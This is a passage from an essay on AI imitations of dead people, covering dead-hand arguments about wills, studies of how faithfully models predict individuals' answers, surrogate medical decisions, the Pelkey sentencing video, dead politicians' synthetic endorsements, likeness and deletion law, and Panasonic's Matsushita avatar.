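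Lam then asks why personal wealth should be different. People can promise a future vote or business decision on certain conditions, just as they can promise a gift of money. They may also care more about their country or company than about their savings. Lam concludes that if death ends control over votes and business decisions, it should also end control over money.

Simple Justice's *Short Take Death Wishes in Wonderland* (2017), a blog post about an earlier version of the argument, called the analogy "flagrantly absurd". Votes and property do differ, since a vote is an equal share in governing everyone and its holder may not sell it, whereas an owner may sell a house to anybody. Lam answers that a large fortune also affects the public, particularly when it determines which charities get money. This is persuasive for a big foundation but much less so for a ring left to a granddaughter.

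One of his own examples shows that his claim about business is also too strong. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey put his company under a trust that funds a school for orphans. A founder can therefore keep some control over a firm by leaving its shares to a trust with instructions.

Lam argues that defenders of wills, who often describe a bequest as a delayed gift, assume what they need to prove, which is that ownership survives death. Nobody can give away a house after selling it, and death may end ownership in the same way. He cites the sociologist Max Weber, who found nearly complete freedom to leave property by will only in republican Rome and in English law, which the United States inherited. Lam adds that if control of property could last for ever, a greedy enough generation could leave everything to itself, and the living would merely guard it. If he is right, freedom of bequest seems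 to be a legal choice rather than a natural right, much as Jefferson thought, though a society might still have good reasons to choose it.

Lam next considers harm to the dead. He thinks spreading a lie about a dead person no longer seems wrong if no living person cares about her reputation and the liar has no bad motive. He grants that it is bad when someone's life's work comes to nothing, but he describes an author whose dying wish is to publish his homeopathic cure for pneumonia. The living publish the book out of respect, knowing it is dangerous, and hundreds of readers die. Lam argues that if making the author's work useless harms him, making it deadly harms him at least as much. So the living have to judge whether carrying out a wish would do good, and once they have, the wish itself gives them no further reason to act.

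The last step does not follow, because the case shows that a wish should lose when it conflicts with people's lives, but a wish might still count when little else is at stake. Suppose two schools would make equally good use of the founder's money. Her trustees could reasonably choose the one she would have preferred, and on Pitcher's view she would have some complaint if they tossed a coin instead.

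The argument from incentives is that people save and give more if they expect the law to carry out their wishes after they die. Mill granted that some people had worked harder in the hope of founding a dynasty, but he thought the harm outweighed this benefit and that those able to make large fortunes already had enough motive. Lam maintains that perpetual foundations do less good than those that spend all their money by a set date, citing a book but giving no figures. In *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, a shorter essay for general readers, he also mentions donors such as Bill Gates, who see more value in giving during their lifetimes. These examples don't show how many other people would give less without legal protection for their wishes. Capital Research Center's *What We Owe the Dead* (2018), a reply to Lam's essay, calls respect for dead donors' wishes a central assumption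 in philanthropy. If donors share that assumption, abandoning it might well cost charities money, but those donors might be content with fifty years of protection.

### Rigidity and power

*The Clinch of the Dead Hand*, an old article in the *St. Louis Law Review*, opens with a verse about an income that comes from "a dead man in his grave, who cannot change his mind". The complaint is that his instructions stay the same while the world changes. A separate objection is that the dead should not have the power to decide at all, even if they would use it well. An AI imitation of a dead person that can take in news and answer new questions seems to help with the first problem but not the second.

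| Objection | Type | Does a responsive imitation answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The dead could not foresee new conditions (Mill, Lam) | Rigidity | Largely, if its answers are faithful |
| Moral opinions change (Paine, Mill) | Rigidity | Only if the imitation's values change too |
| The dead crowd out the living (Jefferson, Lam) | Power | No, and it may make this worse |
| The dead never bear the consequences (Lam) | Power | No |
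| The dead who keep control are mostly rich (Lam) | Power | Slightly, for advice but not for money |
| Nobody is left to have interests (Partridge, Lam) | Neither | No |

This division is useful but imperfect. Rigidity has a factual part and a moral part, and an imitation helps mainly with the factual part. Unlike the founder's will, an imitation of her can take in new facts, such as what an online school is. Mill's worry about what a school should teach is harder to address. If the founder had lived another forty years, she might have changed her mind through argument, experience or meeting the pupils. Mill's complaint still applies to an imitation whose values are fixed. If the imitation's values change, it is less clear why her trustees should obey it, since any promise they made was to her.

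Making a dead person's instructions more flexible can also increase that person's power over the living. The founder's will didn't mention online schools, so her trustees were free to decide about them, but an imitation of her would give instructions where the will gave none. Courts can usually apply cy pres only after a charitable purpose fails, and a purpose that keeps adapting may never fail. Madison's limit also becomes difficult to apply, because trustees can compare a fixed set of instructions with the size of the gift, but not a set that keeps growing. If an imitation's word counted as the founder's, it could release her trustees from a pointless promise, but it could also add to what they had promised.

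How much the power objections matter depends mostly on whether the living may refuse to follow the imitation. If trustees can ignore it, they are in the position Paine described, where an old rule continues because living people let it. If they cannot, even a perfectly informed and faithful imitation would be directing people who had no say in choosing it, just as a wise former president has no right to go on governing. Jefferson's point about repeal suggests that a right to refuse may be worth little in practice, because trustees who must justify every departure from the founder's apparent wishes will probably not depart from them often.

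People can ask an imitation for reasons, which they could not do with a will. This resembles accountability, but it does not resolve Lam's complaint that the dead escape the results of their decisions. The founder cannot lose money or her position if her schools fail. Someone who has left but is still alive can at least be ashamed of bad advice given in their name.

Lam's fear of an economy that reflects "the preferences of a past aristocracy" applies more to property than to advice. Influence through property would remain as unequal as the property itself. But a chatbot costs far less than a foundation, so people with no estate to leave could still have an imitation that advises their families. Mill might have welcomed this for those with unpopular opinions.

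Partridge's objection belongs to neither group, because he denies that the dead have interests at all. An AI that imitates a dead founder does not bring her back. If it writes "I want this school to have the money", refusing sets back her interests only if it defeats something she cared about while alive. So even on Pitcher's view of harm, the sentence matters only as evidence of what she cared about.

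## Can a model tell what a dead person would have wanted?

If an AI imitation's reply is at most evidence of what the founder cared about, her trustees need to know how good that evidence is and what exactly it is evidence of. "What she would have wanted" can mean at least three things: what she said she wanted, what she would say if she knew today's facts, or what she would have come to value if she had lived on.

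Suppose one of her letters says that children learn properly only in a room with a teacher. Going by what she said, the trustees should turn the online school down. But she wrote it before video lessons existed, the last village school has since closed, and pupils who don't study online now face a two-hour bus ride. If she cared more about keeping children in the county than about classrooms, she might well say yes once she knew this. If she had lived through those forty years, she might have watched the young people leave anyway, come to care more about the old people they left behind than about schools, and wanted the money spent on something else.

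Her records directly support only the first of these answers. The second requires the trustees or a model to work out which of her reasons mattered most and apply it to facts she never knew. Her letters may help, but they don't settle it. The third depends on experiences she never had, and there may be no single right answer, since different experiences could have changed her in different ways.

Medical ethicists have studied this problem in patients who can no longer make decisions. A surrogate, usually a relative, is often supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *What the patient would have decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen, 2007) argues that this standard gives surrogates little guidance, because it does not specify how competent they should imagine the patient to be or what else they should assume about her outlook and circumstances. *Some comments on the substituted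 judgement standard* (Egonsson, 2010) proposes that surrogates instead infer what the patient actually thought about such decisions, which is close to the first meaning.

People who build predictive models have to pick one meaning of "what the patient would have wanted." On a BMJ blog, the developers of a planned tool for resuscitation decisions wrote that they were unsure what it should predict. The options included the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted there, and the one that patient and doctor would probably have agreed on after talking it over. A model trained on the instructions in patients' files could predict them very accurately and still be wrong about what a patient would have wanted the file to say.

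### How researchers measure fidelity

Researchers can properly measure an imitation's fidelity only if the person it imitates is alive. They collect records from a volunteer, hold back the volunteer's answers to some questions, and have the imitation predict those answers. Because people are not always consistent, the researchers ask the volunteer the same questions again, typically two weeks later. They then divide the share of answers the imitation matches by the share the volunteer repeats. If these are 68% and 80%, the score is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85.

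The imitation got almost a third of the answers wrong, so the 85% is not the share it got right. Nor would a score of 1 mean that it got every answer right. Suppose someone wavers on a question and says yes nine times out of ten, at random. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicts yes will agree with them 90% of the time and score 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82), although it cannot predict when they will say no.

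The score also needs a baseline. Many survey questions have one popular answer, so a model can do fairly well without knowing anything about the individual.

### Experiments with living people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of such imitations. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. A model then received each person's transcript with instructions to imitate them. The imitations scored 0.85 on the survey, against about 0.70 for versions that received only demographic facts such as age and race. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the strongest evidence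 available on whether an imitation matches a particular person, but notes that it covers only questionnaires and set tasks. The study did not follow the participants over a long period or have people who knew them well judge the imitations.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. The last column below shows each of their survey results divided by the participants' own consistency.

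| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75. With the interview, the model closed half of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency, and with the interview and survey together it closed two-thirds. The model had therefore learned about the individuals, and it did not need much material to do so. When the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

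The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, one participant mentioned being enrolled in school, so a model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on general information about people.

The economic games are closer to a founder's decisions, because participants chose how much real money to keep, share or contribute. The personal records did not help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. When participants chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people say they value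 without showing how they act when money is at stake. If so, the founder's speeches would be a poor guide to her spending, and her old accounts might be more useful.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker results. It tested digital twins, which are imitations of survey respondents, each built from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. These twins had scored 0.88 in an earlier test on withheld answers from the same surveys, but nobody had compared them with simpler predictions. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. They measured accuracy by how close each prediction was to the person's actual answer, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

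The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They slightly improved the twins' ability to rank people, for instance by their trust in algorithms. The average correlation between twins and humans was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites another analysis of twins from the same original surveys, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers.

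It is unclear why Park's imitations did so much better. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much. Interviews may provide information that questionnaires miss, although in Park's study the two worked equally well on the General Social Survey. The questions seem the most likely reason, since that survey asks about familiar subjects such as religion and politics, while many of Peng's studies used new material.

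 A question about online schools, put to someone who never saw one, is more like the second kind.

### Patients who cannot decide for themselves

Medicine has a longer record of trying to work out what people would want when they can't answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates predicted their choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patients had chosen them as surrogates, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

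Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. An AI may therefore be able to match trustees who knew the founder personally more easily than those trustees think.

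Machine learning has so far produced similar results. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were correct up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' partners. They were conventional statistical models, not imitations that could talk.

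*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "P4", a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own writing and records to predict which treatment they would want. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani objects that if the records contain the patient's view, the family can read it there, with its date and context. If they don't, Marchegiani argues, the model relies on patterns from other people's writing and presents the result in the patient's style, so the family can't tell it from the patient's real view. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the records and show relevant statements word for word.

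This is a strong argument for showing trustees the founder's letters alongside any prediction. But it leaves out the cases in between, where the records imply an answer without stating it, as with the student who probably had no supervisor. A model may detect such implications in thousands of pages that no trustee will read. It could also list the passages it relied on, so the trustees could judge the inference.

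Testing an imitation can also change the person it is supposed to match. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) studied a prototype agent that speaks for people in planning their future care. Participants and agent agreed in 86.7% of cases, but in about 12% of cases the agent had opposed the participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, told Asia Research News that high agreement could reflect acquiescence or "simply an agreeable model". A founder who wants to test her own imitation should write down her answers before she sees its replies.

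### From the living to the dead

All these experiments compare a prediction with a living person's answer. After the founder's death, nobody can ask her about online schools or check whether she would give the same answer twice. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that many incapacitated patients can't be asked either, and that illness may have changed even those who recover. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer and comparing the results with those of human surrogates. That is a reasonable way to choose between methods, but it can't confirm any particular answer given in a dead person's name.

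A good score from the founder's lifetime also becomes less informative as time passes. Park's participants answered again after two weeks, but the founder's trustees are asking after forty years. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients kept the same preferences about end-of-life care, but about 30% changed them unpredictably. The paper distinguishes predicting a patient's present preferences about a future illness from predicting the preferences of the person who will have that illness. The second task corresponds to the third meaning of what the founder would have wanted, and a model that does the first well may not do the second well.

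Researchers could study part of this problem with living people by building an imitation of someone from their records up to 2006, say, and testing it on what that person thinks in 2026. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages to compare ways of building imitations, and found that their fidelity depended on the period the messages covered. One volunteer is too few to show how quickly imitations go out of date, and even a large study could not cover changes that happen after all its participants have died.

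Each year, the questions also move further from what the person left on record. When Zhang Xuefeng's admissions advice goes out of date, an operator can supply the new rules, but not how he would have weighed them. The twins in Peng's study did worse on political questions and on those where one answer seemed more socially acceptable, and disputes about a founder's values are likely to involve both.

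The host model's own tendencies fill the gaps in a person's record. The twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Park's imitations built from both interviews and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%, so detailed records can overcome this tendency on some questions.

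The direction of the errors also matters. Peng's twins gave answers that were more trusting of people, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring, than those of their humans. An imitation with a similar bias might approve an online school because its host model is biased towards technology, and the trustees would read the approval as the founder's. Park and colleagues found almost no overall shift towards liberal or conservative answers, but a model with no overall political bias can still be biased about schools.

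Long conversations may strengthen the host model's influence. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites research in which models playing assigned characters in political debates drifted towards the models' own default positions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that repeating the full character description reduces drift. It also warns that "stability is not validity", since repeating a wrong description preserves its errors.

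Over forty years, an operator would almost certainly have to replace the host model, and the founder's answers could change even if her records did not. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gave six models the same summaries of people and compared the results with a human reference value for how people rate the humanity of others across party lines. The gap between the model's result and the human value was 23.7 with GPT-5.4 and 74.9 with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Newer models did not always have smaller gaps. The gap was 23.9 with Qwen3.5-27B and 29.2 with its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B. These are differences between groups, so they do not show how often one person's answers would change, but they make it risky to assume that an imitation's opinions will stay the same after an upgrade.

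The trustees could keep a set of questions that the founder answered while she was alive and test each new model on them before using it. This would catch a model that contradicted her on those questions. But if the old model approved the online school and the new one rejected it, both might still pass, and none of her answers would show which was right.

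## Who decides what an AI imitation of a dead person says?

If the old model approves the founder's online school and the new one rejects it, the operator has to choose between them because the founder can't. The operator has already decided which of her letters to include, how the instructions describe her, and which host model writes the answers. An operator who wants the school approved could include her letters about keeping children in the county and leave out the one about classrooms. He could also ask the question ten times in slightly different words and show the trustees only the reply he liked.

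On this view, the values an imitation expresses are often its operator's, and the dead person mainly supplies the authority, so the fear of rule by the dead is partly misplaced. If a trustee proposes a school in his own name, he has to defend it to his colleagues, but if the founder's imitation proposes it, they may feel that they are arguing with her. This can happen even when the operator is honest, because anyone who fills gaps in a dead person's record will tend to fill them with what seems reasonable to himself.

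Most families and small charities would probably rent an imitation from a company, which would control the host model, the output filters and the timing of upgrades. The company could make all its imitations avoid religion or praise its products, and an heir would have trouble telling whether an answer reflected company policy or the dead person's views.

Detailed records can keep an imitation's answers close to the person's own, as in Park's experiments, and this limits the operator's influence over what it says. The operator has the most freedom on questions the records barely cover, but trustees would most want help with those same questions.

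### Keeping Zhang Xuefeng up to date

Living people made these choices for the unofficial AI versions of Zhang Xuefeng, the Chinese admissions adviser. On 6 September 2026, Shi and DiFranzo ran six searches on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote. They opened 472 posts, kept the 115 directly about AI versions of Zhang, and read their comments, 917 of which contained text. They looked for recurring themes and did not try to count how many people held each opinion.

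One commenter argued that even the living Zhang would have lost his value to the public if he had just repeated last year's advice. Another asked who would track changing policies, universities and job markets without pay. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the living people who do this work control what Zhang appears to recommend, since they choose which new facts matter and how his earlier views apply to them.

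The makers were shaping the advice before any update. One maker advertised three ways of speaking, from blunt advice to a gentler style that offered reassurance first. The user can influence the answers too. A commenter who had used one of the systems said it repeated the user's own inclination in Zhang's style. Someone already leaning towards a law degree could come away believing that a famous adviser had recommended it.

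The family that used a Zhang package to help a younger sibling choose courses kept more control than this. They knew little about admissions, and the older sibling prepared several lists of options, including one weighted towards employment and value for money and another towards the student's interests and possible further study. The package supplied rules of thumb, such as considering what happens to ordinary graduates and working backwards from likely jobs. The process brought up fields the family had not considered, including supply-chain management and media operations. The family then compared the options with the student's strengths and the physical demands of the work, and did not accept good job prospects as enough reason to choose a course.

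This is one family's account of its own behaviour, and few families would go to as much trouble. One seller offered parents a personal consultation with Zhang at home, but explained at the end of the advertisement that he only installed the software. One of the researchers set up a package for relatives and found it hard to tell whether its recommendations were sound. That researcher has a background in computer science, so the problem was presumably not knowing enough about admissions.

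People also disagreed about whether anyone had the right to run these systems. One poster asked whether Zhang's family or company had approved them, and pointed out that makers who charge nothing still gain attention and followers. Defenders replied that free help for ordinary families was in keeping with his commitments, and one commenter said that opposing his return meant opposing poorer families. They had a point about cost, since a 2024 report listed admissions packages associated with his service at 11,999 and 17,999 yuan. But they were inferring his permission from their own account of his values, and another commenter challenged people who assumed he would have agreed.

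Other posts shared warnings about videos in which an AI Zhang predicted the essay questions in the national entrance examination. Predicting an unpublished question has little to do with comparing degree courses, but his name made the prediction sound expert, and he could not refuse to take part.

### The Pelkey video

In an Arizona manslaughter case, the likeness of the dead man, Christopher Pelkey, helped persuade a judge. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a road rage confrontation at a red light in Chandler in November 2021. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court threw out the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter. He was sentenced on 1 May 2025.

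Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had collected 48 statements from people who knew him but could not finish her own. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*, reported for NPR that Wales had not forgiven the killer, but in her head she could hear her brother forgiving him, so she wrote a script from her brother's point of view. Her husband, Tim Wales, and their business partner, Scott Yentzer, turned it into a video in a few days. They used several AI tools, a clip of Pelkey about four and a half minutes long, and the photograph from his funeral, which they edited to remove a pair of sunglasses and trim his beard.

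The video showed a synthetic likeness reading a script. It was not an AI imitation in the full sense, because no language model chose the words, but this makes it a particularly clear example of an operator using a dead person's authority to support the operator's own words.

The figure first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It thanked the people who had come and told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," it said. "I always have and I still do."

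News reports disagree about whether this amounted to forgiveness. A CNN story carried by the Texas television station KVIA said the AI Pelkey expressed forgiveness, and Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, wrote that it forgave the killer. Pereira (2025), in *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing*, wrote that it "sought forgiveness", which looks like a mistake, since the quoted lines don't ask for any. They don't include "I forgive you" either. Most listeners would probably hear forgiveness in them, but taken literally they state a belief. Wales imagined her brother saying "I forgive him" but wrote something slightly weaker, which the judge interpreted as a stronger statement than the one she wrote.

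Judge Todd Lang told the court that he loved the AI. He called the video genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", which he thought matched the character he had heard about that day. He noted that the family wanted the maximum sentence but that he had not heard Pelkey ask for it. He then imposed 10½ years, the longest term available without aggravating factors, which prosecutors had not alleged. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The sentence does not suggest that the video moved the judge towards mercy. The video may instead have made Pelkey more sympathetic and his death seem worse.

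On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. The defence had not objected to the video at the hearing (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*), so the judges could intervene only for fundamental error, a demanding standard for mistakes that nobody challenged at the time. They found that the trial judge's reliance on the video met that standard because it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

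The state had defended the video partly as faithful to Wales's brother, arguing that she had been close to him, that the script reflected what she believed he would have said, and that it was consistent with a statement he had written himself, which another family member read in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

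The judges objected that the video presented Wales's beliefs about her brother as his own voice, whether or not she had guessed correctly. In an earlier case, the Arizona Supreme Court had found that photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave were close to the limit of what a sentencing judge should see, and those photographs, unlike the AI figure, recorded a real event. The AI figure also said the video was a true representation of who Pelkey was, in contrast to his portrayal in the courtroom. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

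Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, had made a similar complaint soon after the sentencing. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism* quotes him comparing the video to Geppetto putting words in Pinocchio's mouth. Lamm contrasted the script with Pelkey's last words, which witnesses said were a challenge to fight.

The case casts doubt on the common claims that labels prevent people from being misled and that professionals are hard to sway. An experienced judge had just heard that he was watching an AI recreation, yet he still treated its message as the dead man's. Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in legal cases, saw no major problem in 2025 because the audience was a judge and not a jury. Wales thinks the viral clip of the judge's remarks is unfair to him, and says he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned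 the video once. But as Bot Mutiny points out, he refers to it several times in the excerpt in the appeal ruling. The appeal judges said they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it played a part.

The same judge is due to resentence Horcasitas. Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the script herself. If she does, the court will hear the same sentiments, this time from the person who wrote them. The founder's trustees could similarly treat each reply as the operator's estimate of the founder's opinion and put the operator's name on it.

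### Endorsements from dead politicians

The benefit of choosing what the dead say is more obvious for politicians than for grieving relatives. In January 2024, an AI imitation of M. Karunanidhi, a former leader of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared on a screen at a book launch. It praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, who was then the state's chief minister.

The following month, the main opposition party, the AIADMK, released a message in the cloned voice of its late leader, Jayalalithaa. It criticised Stalin's party and asked supporters to back Edappadi Palaniswami, who had won control of the AIADMK in a long struggle after her death in 2016. Jayalalithaa herself had twice picked O. Panneerselvam to stand in for her as chief minister, but Palaniswami's side expelled him from the party in 2022. She might have come to prefer Palaniswami if she had lived,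 but the people who released the recording already backed him.

It is hard to show that either message changed any votes. Stalin's alliance won every seat in Tamil Nadu at that year's national election and the AIADMK won none, for reasons that had little to do with synthetic voices. The two messages show how a dead leader can be made to take a side in a dispute that began after their death. A party can also commission a new message for each campaign.

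### Whose consent counts

Anyone who wants to stop an imitation of a dead person will probably turn first to the law on likeness. In California, the right to control commercial use of a dead person's name, voice and appearance lasts for 70 years after death, if these had commercial value. The person can sell the right while alive or leave it by will, and otherwise it goes to close family. Since 2025, the state has also required consent for realistic digital replicas of such people in films, recordings and similar works, with exceptions such as news and parody.

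Since 2021, New York has protected performers and other people with commercially valuable identities for 40 years after they die, if they lived in the state at the time of death. The original rule on digital replicas of performers applied only if the public was likely to think the use was authorised, and a clear disclaimer could prevent liability. The state tightened those provisions in December 2025.

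These laws protect actors and singers better than they protect the founder. A company that sold a chatbot under her name might need her heirs' permission if the name had commercial value. But a text-only system that advised her trustees in private would not reproduce her voice or face, and its use would probably not count as commercial.

Commercial value matters less in Chinese law. Article 994 of the Civil Code lets close relatives sue over harm to a dead person's name, likeness, reputation and some other personal interests. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes that applies this article to digital recreations. Courts should support relatives' claims if someone infringes those interests by making or using an avatar of the dead person without permission, according to *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service,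 央视新闻.

The rule for the living is stricter. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* explains that using or publishing a recognisable avatar of a living person without consent is enough to violate that person's rights. Relatives of the dead seem to need to show that the avatar infringed a protected interest. Someone who published a polite and accurate avatar of a dead teacher might therefore have a better defence than someone who published one of a living teacher.

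According to CADE Project's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*, a model provider may also be liable under the guidance if it learns that its system is generating infringing content and does not act in time, as may a user who deliberately prompts the system to produce such content. Zhang's relatives might therefore be able to complain to a host model's provider as well as to the independent developers.

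It is less clear whether they could object to the training itself. According to China Youth Daily's account of the guidance, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026), developers may generally train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. Uses that significantly affect the person still need consent where the law requires it. The court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful, because opinion was too divided. Both the personal information rules and the copyright question could matter to Zhang's family, since the packages draw on his public work.

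These laws usually give the decision to heirs or relatives after the person dies. In Arizona, Pelkey's sister wrote the script and his brother-in-law produced the video, so a rule requiring the family's consent would not have stopped it. Karunanidhi's son led the party that benefited from his father's simulated endorsement. Relatives often know the dead person best, but they may also have the most to gain from what the imitation says, particularly if it gives an opinion on the estate.

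### The right to stay dead

Some legal scholars want to give more weight to what the dead person would have accepted. In *A Right to Be Left Dead* (2024), Mark Bartholomew argues for legal protection against digital reanimation without consent. Victoria Haneman, in *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), proposes giving a dead person's representative a limited right to delete the data that others could use to build an imitation.

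China already has something close to a deletion right. Its personal information law lets close relatives, for their own lawful interests, ask for a dead person's information to be corrected or deleted, unless that person arranged otherwise while alive.

Deletion works best before anyone has built the imitation. A family can ask an email provider to erase an account, but would struggle to recall a free instruction package that thousands of people had copied. If an operator has fine-tuned a model on the emails, deleting them does not remove what the model learned. A deletion right also forces relatives to choose between keeping old letters and preventing their use in an imitation, unless the law separates permission to read the letters from permission to build an imitation from them.

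Surveys suggest that people care strongly about the dead person's own decision. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2023), Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 American adults about a scenario in which others recreate a dead young woman. This was acceptable to 58% if she had consented, but to only 3% if she had refused. When asked about themselves, 59% did not want anyone to recreate them. The sample was small, and people may change their minds as such systems become familiar. Even so, the gap makes it hard to defend a rule that lets relatives overrule a clear refusal.

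Someone can agree to be imitated without agreeing to everything the imitation does. Shi and DiFranzo treat approving a reconstruction, approving a particular task and approving indefinite service as separate commitments. Zhang might have allowed a free admissions assistant for a year or two but objected to the examination predictions. The founder might have wanted an imitation to tell her grandchildren stories but not to advise her trustees. A general consent form would not distinguish these uses, and operators have a strong incentive to interpret it broadly.

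### Protection for the living

Laws on likeness and deletion mostly protect dead people from having their identity used without permission, and relatives or whoever owns the rights can bring the claim. These laws give much less protection to a pupil who loses a school place because the founder's imitation advised against the school. Some other rules do protect living people, as the table shows.

| Rule | Who can use it | Who benefits most |
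|---|---|---|
| Likeness rights in California and New York | Heirs or owners of the rights | The dead person and the heirs |
| Article 994 in China | Close relatives | The dead person and the family |
| Haneman's proposed deletion right | The dead person's representative | The dead person |
| Chinese rule on fake celebrity endorsements | Buyers whom sellers deceived with AI | The living |
| Fair sentencing in Arizona | The defendant | The living |

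The endorsement rule comes from the same Chinese guidance and lets courts award punitive damages where an AI impersonation amounts to fraud. New York's original test for digital replicas also gave audiences some indirect protection, because it depended on whether the public was likely to be misled. In Arizona, Horcasitas won because he had a right to a fair sentencing. He did not need any right over Pelkey's image, and he won even though Pelkey's family had approved every word the imitation said.

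These protections cover fairly narrow situations. A defendant can appeal against a sentence, and a buyer can sue over a fraudulent advertisement, but a voter who hears a dead leader's endorsement usually has no comparable claim. The founder's trustees wouldn't have one either if their only complaint were that her imitation had too much influence over them.

Consent can even make their position worse. If the founder builds her own imitation, signs the consent forms and leaves it to her foundation, her heirs have no grounds to object under likeness law, and her trustees have more reason to defer to it. An operator could later change the host model or add new material and still rely on her original consent.

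## What happens when firms keep models of founders and former staff?

In November 2024, Panasonic Holdings announced an AI imitation of Konosuke Matsushita, who founded the company in 1918 and died in 1989. Fortune's *Japan’s ‘god of management’ has come back as an AI avatar* (2024) describes him as still one of Japan's most revered entrepreneurs. Panasonic developed the system with the Matsuo Institute, which is affiliated with the University of Tokyo, using his writings, his speeches and more than 3,000 recordings of his voice. The company said it wanted to pass on his vision because fewer and fewer people had learned from him directly. According to The Japan Times, it also aimed to develop the system further to help make business decisions.

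*「松下幸之助」再現AIシステムの開発* (Onishi, Takagishi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves Matsushita's statements, uses a language model to compose a reply from them, and delivers it with a synthetic voice and face. The developers put his old-fashioned wording into standard modern Japanese and removed repetitive statements. Early replies were short and abstract, so they increased the number of documents used for each reply from five to ten. They also added historical background to the model's instructions and gave priority to statements about ideas such as respect for people.

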